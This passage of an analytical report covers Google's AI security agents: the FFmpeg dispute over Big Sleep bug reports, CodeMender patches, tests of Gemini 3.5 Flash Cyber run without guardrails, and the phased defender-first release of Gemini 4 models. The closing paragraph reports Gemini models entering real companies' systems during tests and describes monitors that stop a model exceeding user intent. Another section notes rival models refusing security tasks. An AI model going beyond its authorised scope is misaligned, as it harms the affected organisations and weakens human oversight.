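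FFmpeg said on X on 17 October that it took security very seriously but that "fixes are written by volunteers". Later that month it asked whether it was "really fair" for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix what the AI found. On 31 October it dismissed a report as "CVE slop". PiunikaWeb (2025) quotes FFmpeg telling Google's side to "just submit a patch".

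Part of the complaint was that the risk did not justify the effort. Hardly anyone has a Smush file, and Google had rated most of its FFmpeg findings low or medium. TechSpot reports that developers felt every automated report came with the same urgency as a critical flaw, so they spent more time on administration than on engineering.

The volunteers also objected to being treated as suppliers. Mark Atwood, an open-source policy expert who used to work at Amazon, said he spent about a week each year explaining to colleagues there that FFmpeg's developers "are not a vendor" and that the company had refused to help fund them. A headline in The New Stack, a technology news site, summarized the demand as "Fund us or stop sending bugs".

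Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the XML library libxml2, had made a similar complaint earlier in 2025. Wellnhofer described hours of unpaid work sorting through security reports, with Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers", and later stepped down. According to PiunikaWeb, FFmpeg claimed that the same pressure had driven away one of its best engineers.

FFmpeg's commit history gives some idea of how much work one obscure decoder can produce. Over 25 days in summer 2025, developers repaired six security problems in the Smush code:

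| Date of fix | Found by | Problem | Later trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OSS-Fuzz | Access outside an array | None recorded |
| 30 July | Big Sleep | Write past the end of an array | None recorded |
| 1 August | OSS-Fuzz | Access outside an array | None recorded |
| 13 August | OSS-Fuzz | Read outside an array | Broke videos from *Mysteries of the Sith* |
| 17 August | OSS-Fuzz | Access outside an array | Broke videos from the first *Rebel Assault* |
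| 21 August | Big Sleep | Use of freed memory | None recorded |

Niedermayer wrote the first five fixes and shared the sixth with Lauss. On 19 August Lauss reported that two of the fixes had stopped real game videos from playing properly, and proposed replacements, which reached the main code on 9 October. Handling a report therefore takes more than the hour or two needed to write a patch, because somebody also has to know the format well enough to notice when a safety check rejects a legitimate file.

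Four of the six problems came from OSS-Fuzz, not an AI agent. Google had also been finding bugs for FFmpeg's developers to fix since long before Big Sleep. Google (2014) described how its engineers began fuzzing FFmpeg and sent the results to Niedermayer, who submitted the first fix on 24 January 2012. Over the next two years, the project accepted more than a thousand fixes. Big Sleep added to the reports Google was already sending, and by then Google had begun announcing them publicly.

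### The case for reporting

The best argument against the volunteers is that a victim did not need to own the game or even know that the format existed. According to OSV's entry, FFmpeg could trigger the flaw merely by checking whether a file was in the Smush format. An attacker could give a malicious file an ordinary name and upload it to a website that converts videos. Any program that included this decoder and examined the file might run the faulty code. A commenter on Slashdot (2025) wrote of old game formats generally that "if someone can code up an exploit using it, it's suddenly a big deal".

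The official records suggest that the danger was moderate. Google's CVE entry gives the flaw a high score of 8.7 but marks the attack as complex. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which found no sign of exploitation and judged that an attack would be hard to automate but could give attackers full control. Neither record includes a working attack. Calling the report "slop" is unfair if that means it was false, but FFmpeg's developers could reasonably doubt that it was urgent.

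Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard argued that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public, even when it adds to maintainers' work for a while. People who depend on FFmpeg can act on a warning before a fix exists, for example by building the library without the affected decoder. Other defenders of Google said that the company had not created the flaw, and that hackers with similar AI tools would soon have found it.

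Project Zero had long made that last argument about its own reports. It reasoned that a team can wait for a fix if nobody else knows of the flaw, but that attackers were increasingly "finding (or acquiring) many of the same vulnerabilities". It could not measure how often this happened. The argument is weaker for an obscure decoder than for a web browser, because attackers have less reason to look for flaws in the decoder.

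These arguments support reporting the flaw, which FFmpeg did not really oppose. PiunikaWeb describes FFmpeg's volunteer maintainers as accepting that finding vulnerabilities is a public service. They wanted a patch with the report, and Google's human researchers already tended to give that kind of help. According to Project Zero's guidance, its researchers often suggest a patch directly and work with maintainers on difficult cases. Big Sleep could produce more reports without a matching increase in that help.

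### The deadline and the early announcement

Big Sleep's reports to FFmpeg were subject to Project Zero's 90-day deadline. A project that had nearly finished a fix could ask for up to 14 more days. If the maintainers said they would not fix the problem, Google published the technical details and marked the report "WontFix". This policy discourages companies from rejecting reports carelessly, but it also means that volunteers who turn down unpaid work expose their project's users to attack.

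For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors set their own timing for fixes. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both vendors were companies that could assign more staff to a problem, which a volunteer project usually cannot do.

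The early announcements, which Google began on 29 July 2025, also gave each report's date and deadline. Willis expected them to help companies that build other people's code into their own products, since those companies could watch for a coming fix. He accepted that the announcements might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to projects whose code nobody else ships. Many products contain FFmpeg, however, so the trial made the most sense for projects like it. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the idea (Schneier 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

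The deadline had little practical effect on the Smush flaw. PiunikaWeb dates the first of the disputed reports to mid-August, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed the Smush flaw by 21 August. The fix also revealed far more than an early announcement would have, because its public description named the decoder and mentioned writing into freed memory. Project Zero considers a public patch roughly equivalent to full disclosure.

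Early announcements may have become riskier since then. Willis called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", which was fair when an expert still needed weeks to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues into working exploits. Once an announcement confirms that a small library has a flaw, attackers have little code to search, whereas in FFmpeg they would still have a huge amount.

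Project Zero has continued the announcements. Its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, covers the team's own reports and not Big Sleep's, but it gives some evidence of how the rules work. On 3 November 2026, the page for that year's reports showed four flaws in the font library FreeType, each closed within four days, and five in the Linux kernel, each fixed within 31. Six reports, one on a Samsung product and five on Google's own Android system and Pixel phones, had passed their deadline without a fix. The numbers are small, and phone makers have more testing to do before they can ship an update. Still, the figures don't suggest that open-source projects in particular needed a deadline to make them act.

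The trial has revealed little about its main question, which is how long a fix takes to reach users. The same list has a column for the date when the first known user's device was protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

The pressure on maintainers may grow. If Google applies Project Zero's new schedule to Big Sleep, then from January 2028 a volunteer project will have only 30 days to deal with each report.

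### CodeMender patches in OSS-Fuzz

On 29 July 2026 Google began sending patches with some of its bug reports. Kilian and Ingram announced that OSS-Fuzz, which until then had only reported flaws, would use CodeMender to write fixes for them. They acknowledged that finding more vulnerabilities "increases the security burden on maintainers". FFmpeg had made a similar complaint nine months earlier.

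The dispute with FFmpeg may have influenced how Google delivers patches through the new service, but there is no public evidence that it did. Google had already announced CodeMender when the dispute began, and Kilian and Ingram do not mention FFmpeg.

The process has six steps:

1. OSS-Fuzz finds an input that makes a project fail because of a memory-safety bug.
2. It passes the details of the crash and the relevant source code to CodeMender.
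3. CodeMender explores several possible explanations in parallel, settles on a root cause and writes a patch.
4. The system tests the patch in an isolated environment. The patched program has to compile, survive the input that crashed it and pass its functional tests.
5. While the service is in beta, a Google engineer reviews the patch.
6. OSS-Fuzz attaches the patch to its private report, and the maintainers decide whether to use it.

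The service covers projects written in C and C++. Those already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive patches without asking for them and can opt out by changing a setting. Google checks each project's rules on AI contributions and sends no patches to projects that restrict them, but projects without a written rule get patches by default.

Starting from a fuzzer's results avoids one of the main problems with AI bug reports. Kilian and Ingram write that purely AI-based scanners often raise false alarms that developers have to investigate, while OSS-Fuzz has a false-positive rate near zero because each bug it reports has already made the program fail. They add that running the most advanced models continuously over a large project costs more than most projects can afford.

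But the new service leaves out the reports that caused the argument. The announcement covers flaws that OSS-Fuzz detects and does not promise patches for those that Big Sleep finds by reading code. In the Smush decoder, the four problems from OSS-Fuzz would have been candidates for the service. The two from Big Sleep, including CVE-2025-59734, would have qualified only if OSS-Fuzz had found them too.

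### Whether a patch saves the maintainer work

A maintainer who receives a ready-made patch still has to understand it, decide whether it belongs in the project, release it and look after the code from then on. A commenter in Hacker News' *FFmpeg to Google* discussion argued that writing the patch is the smaller part of the job. Kilian and Ingram's claim that ready-made patches "relieve maintainers from the burden of securing their projects" is therefore too strong.

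Google, which sells an AI tool for writing patches, acknowledges in its announcement that many people in open source have received large volumes of AI-generated patches "that bring net-negative value" once they count the time it takes to sort and review them. The remark is about AI patches in general. Google presents its own tests and human review as the remedy, and promises that maintainers will see a patch only when Google has high confidence in it.

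The Smush fix of 17 August 2025 is a good test of that promise, even though a person wrote it. It added a check on the position and size of each picture, which stopped the crash that OSS-Fuzz had found but broke the first *Rebel Assault*, whose videos use positions that look invalid. An automatic test would have caught this only if FFmpeg's test collection contained one of the affected videos. To spot the problem by reading the patch, a Google engineer would have needed to know how a 1990s game placed its pictures. Lauss noticed it, having worked on the decoder for months and kept a set of game videos for testing.

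Mierczuk and colleagues tested models from companies other than Google and concluded that highly automated repair systems currently seem more likely to change a program's behaviour, add a new flaw or hide the original one than to fix it. Engineers review the patches from Google's system, so it is not fully automated. If Google ends that review after the beta, maintainers will have to check the patches themselves unless the automatic tests have improved enough to replace it.

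Google has published no results for the service since July, and as of early December 2026 there appear to be no public figures for how many patches OSS-Fuzz has delivered, how many projects accepted or rejected them, or how many opted out. Maintainers do not seem to have publicly described their experience with the service either. Four months is a short time, and a private report may stay closed for much of it. Outsiders would also struggle to compile the figures, because an accepted patch does not have to mention CodeMender, and the libwebp changes did not.

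The most useful measurement would compare the time maintainers spend on reports with and without patches. The patch acceptance rate would be easier to collect but could mislead, since a maintainer might rewrite half of a patch before accepting it. Google could measure both, because it runs the service and receives the feedback.

Other companies have started doing more of the work before they contact a project. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard. Athena removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. By June 2026 it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, though the article does not give the number of patches accepted. The Linux Foundation has set up a similar coalition, Akrites, with a shared team to respond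 to security incidents.

A smaller pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). An organisation that forwards everything its AI produces would leave that sorting to the maintainers.

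## The tests behind the restricted release of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

On 21 July 2026, eight days before OSS-Fuzz began attaching CodeMender's patches to its reports, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. The language model is tuned to find software flaws, confirm them and write patches. Google limited access to governments and "trusted partners", who would use the model through CodeMender in a pilot that Google planned to expand. The same day, Google opened CodeMender to its cloud customers, but with ordinary Gemini models.

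Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, explained that the technology is dual-use, because it helps attackers as well as defenders, and that restricting the release would give defenders a "head start" in fixing critical flaws. To justify the restriction, Google needed to show that the model was good enough to help defenders and that it would give attackers something they could not already get from public models. Popa and Flynn reported four tests and an example from Google's own systems.

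### Two versions of CodeMender

Poireault reports that the customer version runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash by default, with 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash as alternatives. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel say customers can scan their own code, open-source code and other suppliers' software, in languages including C, C++, Java and Python.

TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that customers could use this preview only for testing and evaluation, not in production. The model runs on Google's servers, while builds and simulated attacks run on the customer's side. Google therefore receives excerpts of the code, proposed patches and command output, and may keep session data for up to seven days. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel advertise "zero retention of source code data". Both statements can be true only if the retained session data contains no source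 code, so a cautious customer would want to ask Google whether it does.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that CodeMender was still in preview in November. By then customers could save money by scanning a single folder or only the files that had changed since the last scan. They could also run simulated attacks in an isolated virtual machine and have a person check before the agent wrote local files or ran commands.

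TechRepublic found no published price, partner selection criteria or general release date for Flash Cyber. A volunteer project such as FFmpeg could not tell whether it might qualify.

### The four tests

| Test | Task | Attempts | Compared with | Result, as Google describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Hundreds of known flaws in real software | Up to five calls to the model per final report | Much larger rival models | "Competitive" |
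| Big Sleep team's evaluation | Critical, hard-to-find flaws in complex code such as Chrome and Safari | One | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | Significantly better than both |
| Chrome commit scanning | Undisclosed flaws in changes to Chrome's code | One | Gemini 3.5 Flash and rivals up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Significantly better than 3.5 Flash |
| V8 | Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | The same fixed number of calls for each model | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 confirmed issues, against 47 and 36 |

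"Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster Gemini models. Popa and Flynn argue that a small model suits this work because an agent must examine a huge number of paths through a program, and one expensive call to a large model can become a bottleneck. CodeMender instead calls Flash Cyber several times and combines the results into a single report.

CyberGym is a public benchmark. In its main task, an agent gets a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Allowing five attempts raises scores considerably. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The real gain is smaller because the same model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard flaws.

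Repeated attempts are legitimate, since a defender cares about the result and the cost, not the number of calls. But a fair comparison would give each model the same budget. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* promises a lower price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies charge) than larger models, but doesn't state the price. Five calls to Flash Cyber would cost the same as one call to a rival if each call cost a fifth as much, but two and a half times as much if each cost half as much. The rival scores also came from those models' developers, which chose their own settings, as Popa and Flynn acknowledge in a note.

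CyberGym may also overlap with Google's training data. The benchmark takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, and Popa and Flynn say that more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results helped Google train its models. They do not say whether Google excluded CyberGym's flaws from the training data. Rival models may also have been trained on these flaws, because the bug reports and fixes are public.

### Three tests on browser code

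Popa and Flynn write that the Big Sleep team built its evaluation "independently". Both the team and the model's developers work for Google, so this can only mean independently of those developers. The separation still has some value, because the Big Sleep team knows from its own reports which browser flaws are hard to find. The evaluation also counts only the first attempt, which removes the advantage Flash Cyber had on CyberGym.

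The researchers ran this test without safety guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The results therefore measure the model's capabilities rather than how it would respond to an ordinary user. They show that the extra training improved on Google's general-purpose models, but they do not compare Flash Cyber with other companies' models. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Popa and Flynn do not list the flaws used in it.

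The commit-scanning test used the system that checks changes to Chrome's code. The flaws in the test set had never been public, so no model could have learned about them from the web. This avoids the main weakness of CyberGym, but it also means that nobody outside Google can check the result. Google could publish the test cases once Chrome's users have the fixes, and outsiders could then at least see how difficult the cases were.

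On V8, Flash Cyber found 55 issues, 17% more than plain 3.5 Flash and 53% more than Opus 4.6. The total includes 10 that neither of the other models found. Popa and Flynn don't mention that plain 3.5 Flash must also have found at least two issues that Flash Cyber missed, since it found 47 and at most 45 of those could be among Flash Cyber's 55. In promoting its security products, Google Cloud also says that no single model finds everything the others do, and advises customers to use several.

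This test gave each model the same number of calls rather than the same budget. If Flash Cyber is as cheap as Google suggests, an equal budget might have widened its lead over Opus 4.6. Its lead of eight over 3.5 Flash is less reliable, because a model can find different bugs on each run. Popa and Flynn say Flash Cyber did better "consistently", but they give counts for only one comparison.

They also don't define a "confirmed issue". The definition matters because, by Groß's count, only about a tenth of Big Sleep's V8 reports led to distinct, fixed vulnerabilities. If outsiders had the report numbers, they could look up the 55 issues in Chrome's public bug tracker as Google discloses them and see which ones mattered for security.

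Three of the four tests thus concern browsers, and Popa and Flynn say that Google's models learn to read large projects "like Chromium". Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this code. That helps Chrome's developers, but a bank scanning its payment system has less reason to expect the same gain.

### Newer rivals that refused the task

Popa and Flynn left newer rivals out of the commit-scanning results because those models' guardrails made them refuse the task. They give no separate reason for using Opus 4.6 on V8, but it was probably the same one. The omission is reasonable in one respect, because even a capable model is no use to a defender if it refuses to look for flaws. Google could have made its own model look better by scoring each refusal as a failure, but it did not.

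The tests therefore do not show that Flash Cyber finds more flaws than the best rival models could. Google ran its own model with the guardrails off and had no equivalent version of the newer rivals. It could have asked their makers to run the tasks on unrestricted versions, but it would have had to give competitors details of undisclosed flaws in Chrome. A neutral body, such as a government testing institute, could run all the models without sharing those details with competitors.

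The refusals also support Google's case for restricting access. Guardrails that apply to everyone can block a browser's own security team along with attackers, because both ask the model to do the same thing. A company that first checks who its users are can give defenders a model that does not refuse. How well this works depends on how carefully the company chooses and monitors those users.

### No results for patches

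Google says it tuned Flash Cyber to find flaws and write patches, but the results of the four tests don't show how often its patches were correct. TechRepublic noted that Google had not published patch-acceptance rates, data on regressions (cases where a fix breaks something that used to work), false-positive rates or independent tests in production.

Plain 3.5 Flash, the underlying model, solved 44.1% of PatchBench's 213 tasks without CodeMender's tools, which gives a rough outside estimate of its ability. Flash Cyber may do better because of its extra training. A researcher with access to the preview could run CodeMender with plain 3.5 Flash on the same tasks to see how much Google's tools add.

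### An attack that worked every time

Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used Flash Cyber to search the company's own cloud services. Popa and Flynn report that within two hours the model found flaws that could let an outsider run code on Google's systems, and one that corrupted memory in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time, despite the standard protections against such attacks.

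This is better evidence that the flaws were serious than Project Zero had for the 2024 SQLite bug, for which it presented no working attack. A company can also fix its own cloud service without waiting for users to install an update, so this kind of discovery can protect them quickly.

For the same reason, the example supports keeping the model from the public. An attacker who had the model and the same access to Google's systems could have produced the same exploit and used it. Google's staff could presumably read the company's private code, but attackers sometimes steal such code. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a case in which Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, used a different AI tool on stolen corporate code. The tool found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, and the thieves could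 have searched the same code.

Restricting Flash Cyber helps only to the extent that it can do things public models can't. On V8, plain 3.5 Flash found 85% as many issues. Anyone can use that model, though with guardrails that were probably not applied in the V8 test. The customer version of CodeMender also builds exploits with public models and accepts open-source code, so an attacker might try to become a customer. Google can watch for misuse of its cloud service, which it could not do if people ran the model themselves.

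The restriction may matter more for the hardest flaws, on which Flash Cyber did much better than Google's public models in the Big Sleep team's evaluation. The most direct test would be to give plain 3.5 Flash the same cloud services and see whether it could write the same exploit, but Popa and Flynn do not mention doing this.

Nobody outside Google can check the two-hour account, because it concerns private systems and the announcement does not identify the flaws. The announcement also omits the number of unsuccessful sessions and the guidance the security team gave the model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticised another Google announcement about an operating system built by AI agents as "effectively a press release", and noted that it described a single run. They credited Google with publishing the cost of that run, $916.92. Popa and Flynn give no cost for the cloud example, although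 low cost is their main argument for a small model.

### Agents on Google's own code

According to Popa and Flynn, Flash Cyber was already finding and fixing flaws in the code of Chrome, Android, Google Cloud, Google's advertising business and YouTube. Besides Chrome's AI tools, Google has described three other systems that search its code, and their figures differ in how much an outsider can check:

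| System | Figures from Google | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning of infrastructure code | Hundreds of flaws stopped per month | Very little, because the flaws never entered the code |
| PageBreak | Over 500 flaws in Google's web applications | A few cases that Google has described |
| Mantis | Over 85% fewer tokens needed to read a large codebase | The basic method, since its core is open source |

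The broadest account, *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026), says that agents check every change to the hundreds of millions of lines of code that Google deploys on its infrastructure. A flaw stopped at this stage never reaches users, as with the 2024 SQLite bug, but here the checking is routine.

"Hundreds per month" may still overstate what the agents add, because developers review each other's changes and run tests before the code goes live, and they would have caught some of the same flaws. Google could estimate the agents' contribution by having them examine a sample of changes without telling the developers what they find, then counting the flaws that reviewers and tests missed. Someone would have to fix those flaws before release.

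Betz and Shah (2026) report in Google Cloud's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* newsletter that less than 7% of the alerts from simple AI scanning were correct. Mantis, a scanning framework that Google Cloud uses internally, first writes short summaries of the files and combines them into summaries of each folder and of the whole codebase. One agent uses these to choose the riskiest areas, and others read the code there in detail. Further agents remove duplicates and weak findings, and the system runs a trial exploit in an isolated environment before it alerts a developer.

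Betz and Shah do not report what share of Mantis's own alerts are correct, so the 7% shows how bad the problem was but not how far Google has solved it. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) describes the open-source release. Outsiders can test it on code with known flaws, but Google keeps a fuller version for itself and its customers.

### PageBreak and the value of a clear test

PageBreak, which Google disclosed in September 2026, searches the company's web applications and is known mainly for finding cross-site scripting flaws. These flaws let an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser as if it belonged to the website, so the attacker may be able to read the visitor's data or act in their name. PageBreak began as a pilot in November 2025 and became a full internal tool in January 2026, according to the Czech magazine article *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat*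 (Česáková, 2026).

An AI agent first suggests a way an attacker might get code into a page. A separate program, which does not use AI, then tries the attack on a running copy of the application and checks whether the code runs in the browser. Google says this leaves almost no false alarms for the kinds of flaw the program can check. Česáková points out that the check cannot reveal flaws the agent never suspected.

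One of the flaws involved a cache, which stores responses so that a server doesn't have to produce the same one repeatedly. A Google server copied part of the web address into a script it sent back, but the cache ignored that part when checking whether two requests were the same. An attacker could therefore use a web address that altered the script, and the cache might then deliver the altered script to other people. This account is detailed enough for an expert to judge whether the flaw is plausible. Google has not published a complete list of the affected applications or a breakdown by severity, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 500 flaws were as serious as this one.

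Only two of the flaws were in applications built with Google's "high-assurance" web frameworks, which are designed to prevent such mistakes. The Taiwanese news report *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026) takes this as confirmation that safe design works better than later repairs. That is probably true, but the comparison also depends on how many applications of each kind PageBreak tested. The report adds that PageBreak relies on Google's single code repository and large scanning systems, which a small company would struggle to copy. Google plans to connect PageBreak to CodeMender so that each finding comes with a suggested fix.

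PageBreak's check, like the crash test in Naptime and Big Sleep, gives a yes-or-no answer. SecurityBrief US reports that Google says in its own guidance that agents work best with such checks, and is more cautious about errors in business logic or access rules. If a hospital's website shows one patient another's records, for instance, nothing crashes, and an agent can recognise the mistake only if it has information about who should have access. The four Flash Cyber tests provide little evidence about such errors, which matter more than memory bugs in the software of many companies to which Google offers CodeMender.

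### Google's commercial interest

Google uses its security research to sell products. Google Cloud's customer guide *Vulnerability management with AI* cites Naptime and Big Sleep as proof that the company has transformed how it handles vulnerabilities. Google announced Flash Cyber in the same post as two new commercial models, and CodeMender is part of its paid security package, AI Threat Defense. Saying that a model is too dangerous for general release also advertises how capable it is, and a customer who cannot get it may buy the version that is for sale instead.

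Google may still be right about the danger despite that interest. It gives up some revenue by limiting Flash Cyber to a small group, and it would face heavy criticism if criminals used the model in a major attack. But it benefits when readers believe both that AI attacks are becoming much more dangerous and that AI tools are the answer, so its unsupported statements on either point need outside confirmation.

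Customer testimonials add only a little evidence. A security manager at the brokerage Robinhood said that CodeMender consistently found critical flaws that its other AI tools had missed. Ivan Fontarensky of Thales, a French technology group with early access through Google's Fairwind Program, saw the "potential" to cut the time to find vulnerabilities by more than 95%, but did not say what Thales had measured or how many flaws the faster search missed. Thales also supplies threat intelligence for one of Google's cloud security products, and Palo Alto Networks, which praised CodeMender at its launch, provides the technology behind another.

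Google has promised to let CodeMender's customers choose other companies' models. Customers could then compare Google's models with its rivals' in the same agent, on the same code and with the same budget, and publish the results if Google's terms allow it.

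## Giving Gemini 4 to cyber defenders first

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber was a small model with a narrow purpose. In autumn 2026 Google extended the same policy to its flagship models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, by giving them to selected defenders before ordinary developers and consumers. Its main public argument was that defenders need a head start. This differs from the claims it had made for Big Sleep and CodeMender.

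### From "highly experimental" to "head start"

| Date | Google's wording | Results cited | Agents named |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "highly experimental" | One SQLite bug, fixed before release | Big Sleep |
| July 2025 | "a game changer" | Several real flaws, including CVE-2025-6965 | Big Sleep |
| October 2025 | "tipping the scales" | New flaws in well-tested software, without figures | Big Sleep and CodeMender |
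| July 2026 | "a head start" | Tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | CodeMender, and Big Sleep as the team behind one test |
| September 2026 | "a vital adaptation window" | No counts of flaws or fixes | CodeMender |

The researchers who found the first SQLite bug wrote the 2024 statement. *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, in a passage Hasnain quotes, calls the discovery "a moment of validation and success" but stresses how experimental the result was. The researchers also hoped for an asymmetric advantage for defenders, so Google's optimism dates back to the start of Big Sleep. The later statements came mostly from executives, who were still optimistic but left out most of the caveats.

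In a July 2025 post, Walker called security agents a game changer because they free security teams to work on complex threats. His main example was the SQLite flaw that Google says attackers were about to use. He ended the post more cautiously, writing that the summer's advances had "the potential to be game-changing".

Three months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, wrote that Google was "tipping the scales in favor of AI for good" and that AI could create a "decisive advantage" for defenders. They gave no figures for either agent, though CodeMender's 72 fixes appeared in a separate announcement the same day. They called shifting the balance towards defenders "a long-term, enduring effort", which suggests they did not think it had shifted yet.

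By May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group was advertising a security package that included CodeMender. It said the package would deploy "verified fixes faster than adversaries can exploit them". In July, Popa and Flynn restricted Flash Cyber. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), they said this would give "frontline defenders a head start" while limiting misuse.

A decisive or asymmetric advantage means that AI helps defenders more than attackers. A head start means only that defenders get the help first, and it assumes that attackers will eventually get something similar. The head-start claim is newer and more modest, and Google could be right about it even if AI turned out to favour attackers in the long run. But it needs evidence of how long the lead lasts and how much defenders repair in that time, which Big Sleep's bug counts and CodeMender's accepted patches can't show.

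### The Fairwind Program

Google opened the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 to manage this early access. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, named three groups that Google would admit first:

- governments and national cybersecurity authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- "core technology platforms", whose software many other organisations depend on

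For use with CodeMender, members first received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a successor to the model Google had restricted in July. Flynn wrote that members could now produce "deployment-ready patches in minutes" instead of spending weeks on manual repairs, but gave no acceptance or error rates for those patches.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the conditions for access. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A member may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing staff, and may not share or resell it. The member must track how its staff use the model, and staff must log in individually with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Permitted work includes authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research.

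Flynn counted more than 650 participating partners. Suppose each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per month of letting an outsider reach the model, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one lapse would then be 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48% a month. Small risks add up across this many partners, so the login rules and usage tracking matter as much as the initial background check. Because the model runs as a service, Google can also cut off a misused account.

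The entry rules suit large organisations. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and members need a security team so that they can limit access to its staff. A volunteer project such as FFmpeg may have neither, even though millions of people use products that contain its code. Flynn's third group could include such projects, but the announcement describes no way for them to apply.

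### Argon and Carbon

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 2 September | Fairwind opens with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| 30 September | Argon goes to Fairwind members and Google's own teams |
| 28 October | Google announces Carbon, at first for a subset of defenders |
| 10 November | Carbon opens to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |

Argon is a general-purpose model used for software engineering and office work as well as security. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Fairwind members and Google's staff received a version without the cyber guardrails. They therefore avoid the kind of refusals that kept some newer rival models out of Google's July tests.

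Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that as part of this approach Google was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers, strengthening its safeguards against cyber and weapons-related misuse, and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Paying users of Google's API and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan would get access next. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, noted that Google had not confirmed a date for general release. On 13 October Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on its safety work for the model.

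The early results Google described are promising but hard to check. Wiz, its cloud security business, used Argon in a free scanning programme for public infrastructure and found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Zorz points out that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, so it is unclear whether the discovery had made patients any safer by the time Google announced it.

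In another Wiz test, models probed live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon beat 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the systems, finding flaws and demonstrating them. This fits a prediction by Google Cloud's deSouza, who told customers in April 2026 that they "shouldn't expect to see a cyber version that's different", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. Google released a cyber version three months later, but by the end of September its general model was better at this work. The policy then had a bigger drawback, because Google could no longer restrict its best cyber model without holding back its main product.

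Argon's agents also do defensive work that doesn't depend on finding individual bugs, such as translating C and C++ code into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. One finished job replaced 32,000 lines in the video decoder libgav1. Another, covering more than 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel, was still in testing and review. A successful translation removes many memory-safety bugs that nobody has found yet, and attackers gain little from it.

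Google released Carbon in much the same way. According to *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company planned to start with a few defenders, add other Fairwind members gradually, and refine the safeguards before opening the model more widely. Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, 54.8% on a test of judging whether flaws are exploitable, and 71.0% on a test of fixing them. The tests use different tasks, so the scores do not show that Carbon is better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Google ran the tests without guardrails, so the scores reflect the version for vetted defenders more closely than the public one.

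*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November, 13 days after the launch. The same day, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messenger. Like the Rust translations, such a proof mainly benefits defenders, though it covers only the properties someone has stated.

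Even when its users are vetted, a model without guardrails can be dangerous because it can go beyond its task. Google publicly confirmed that Gemini models entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. For Argon, Google describes separate monitors that follow the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended.

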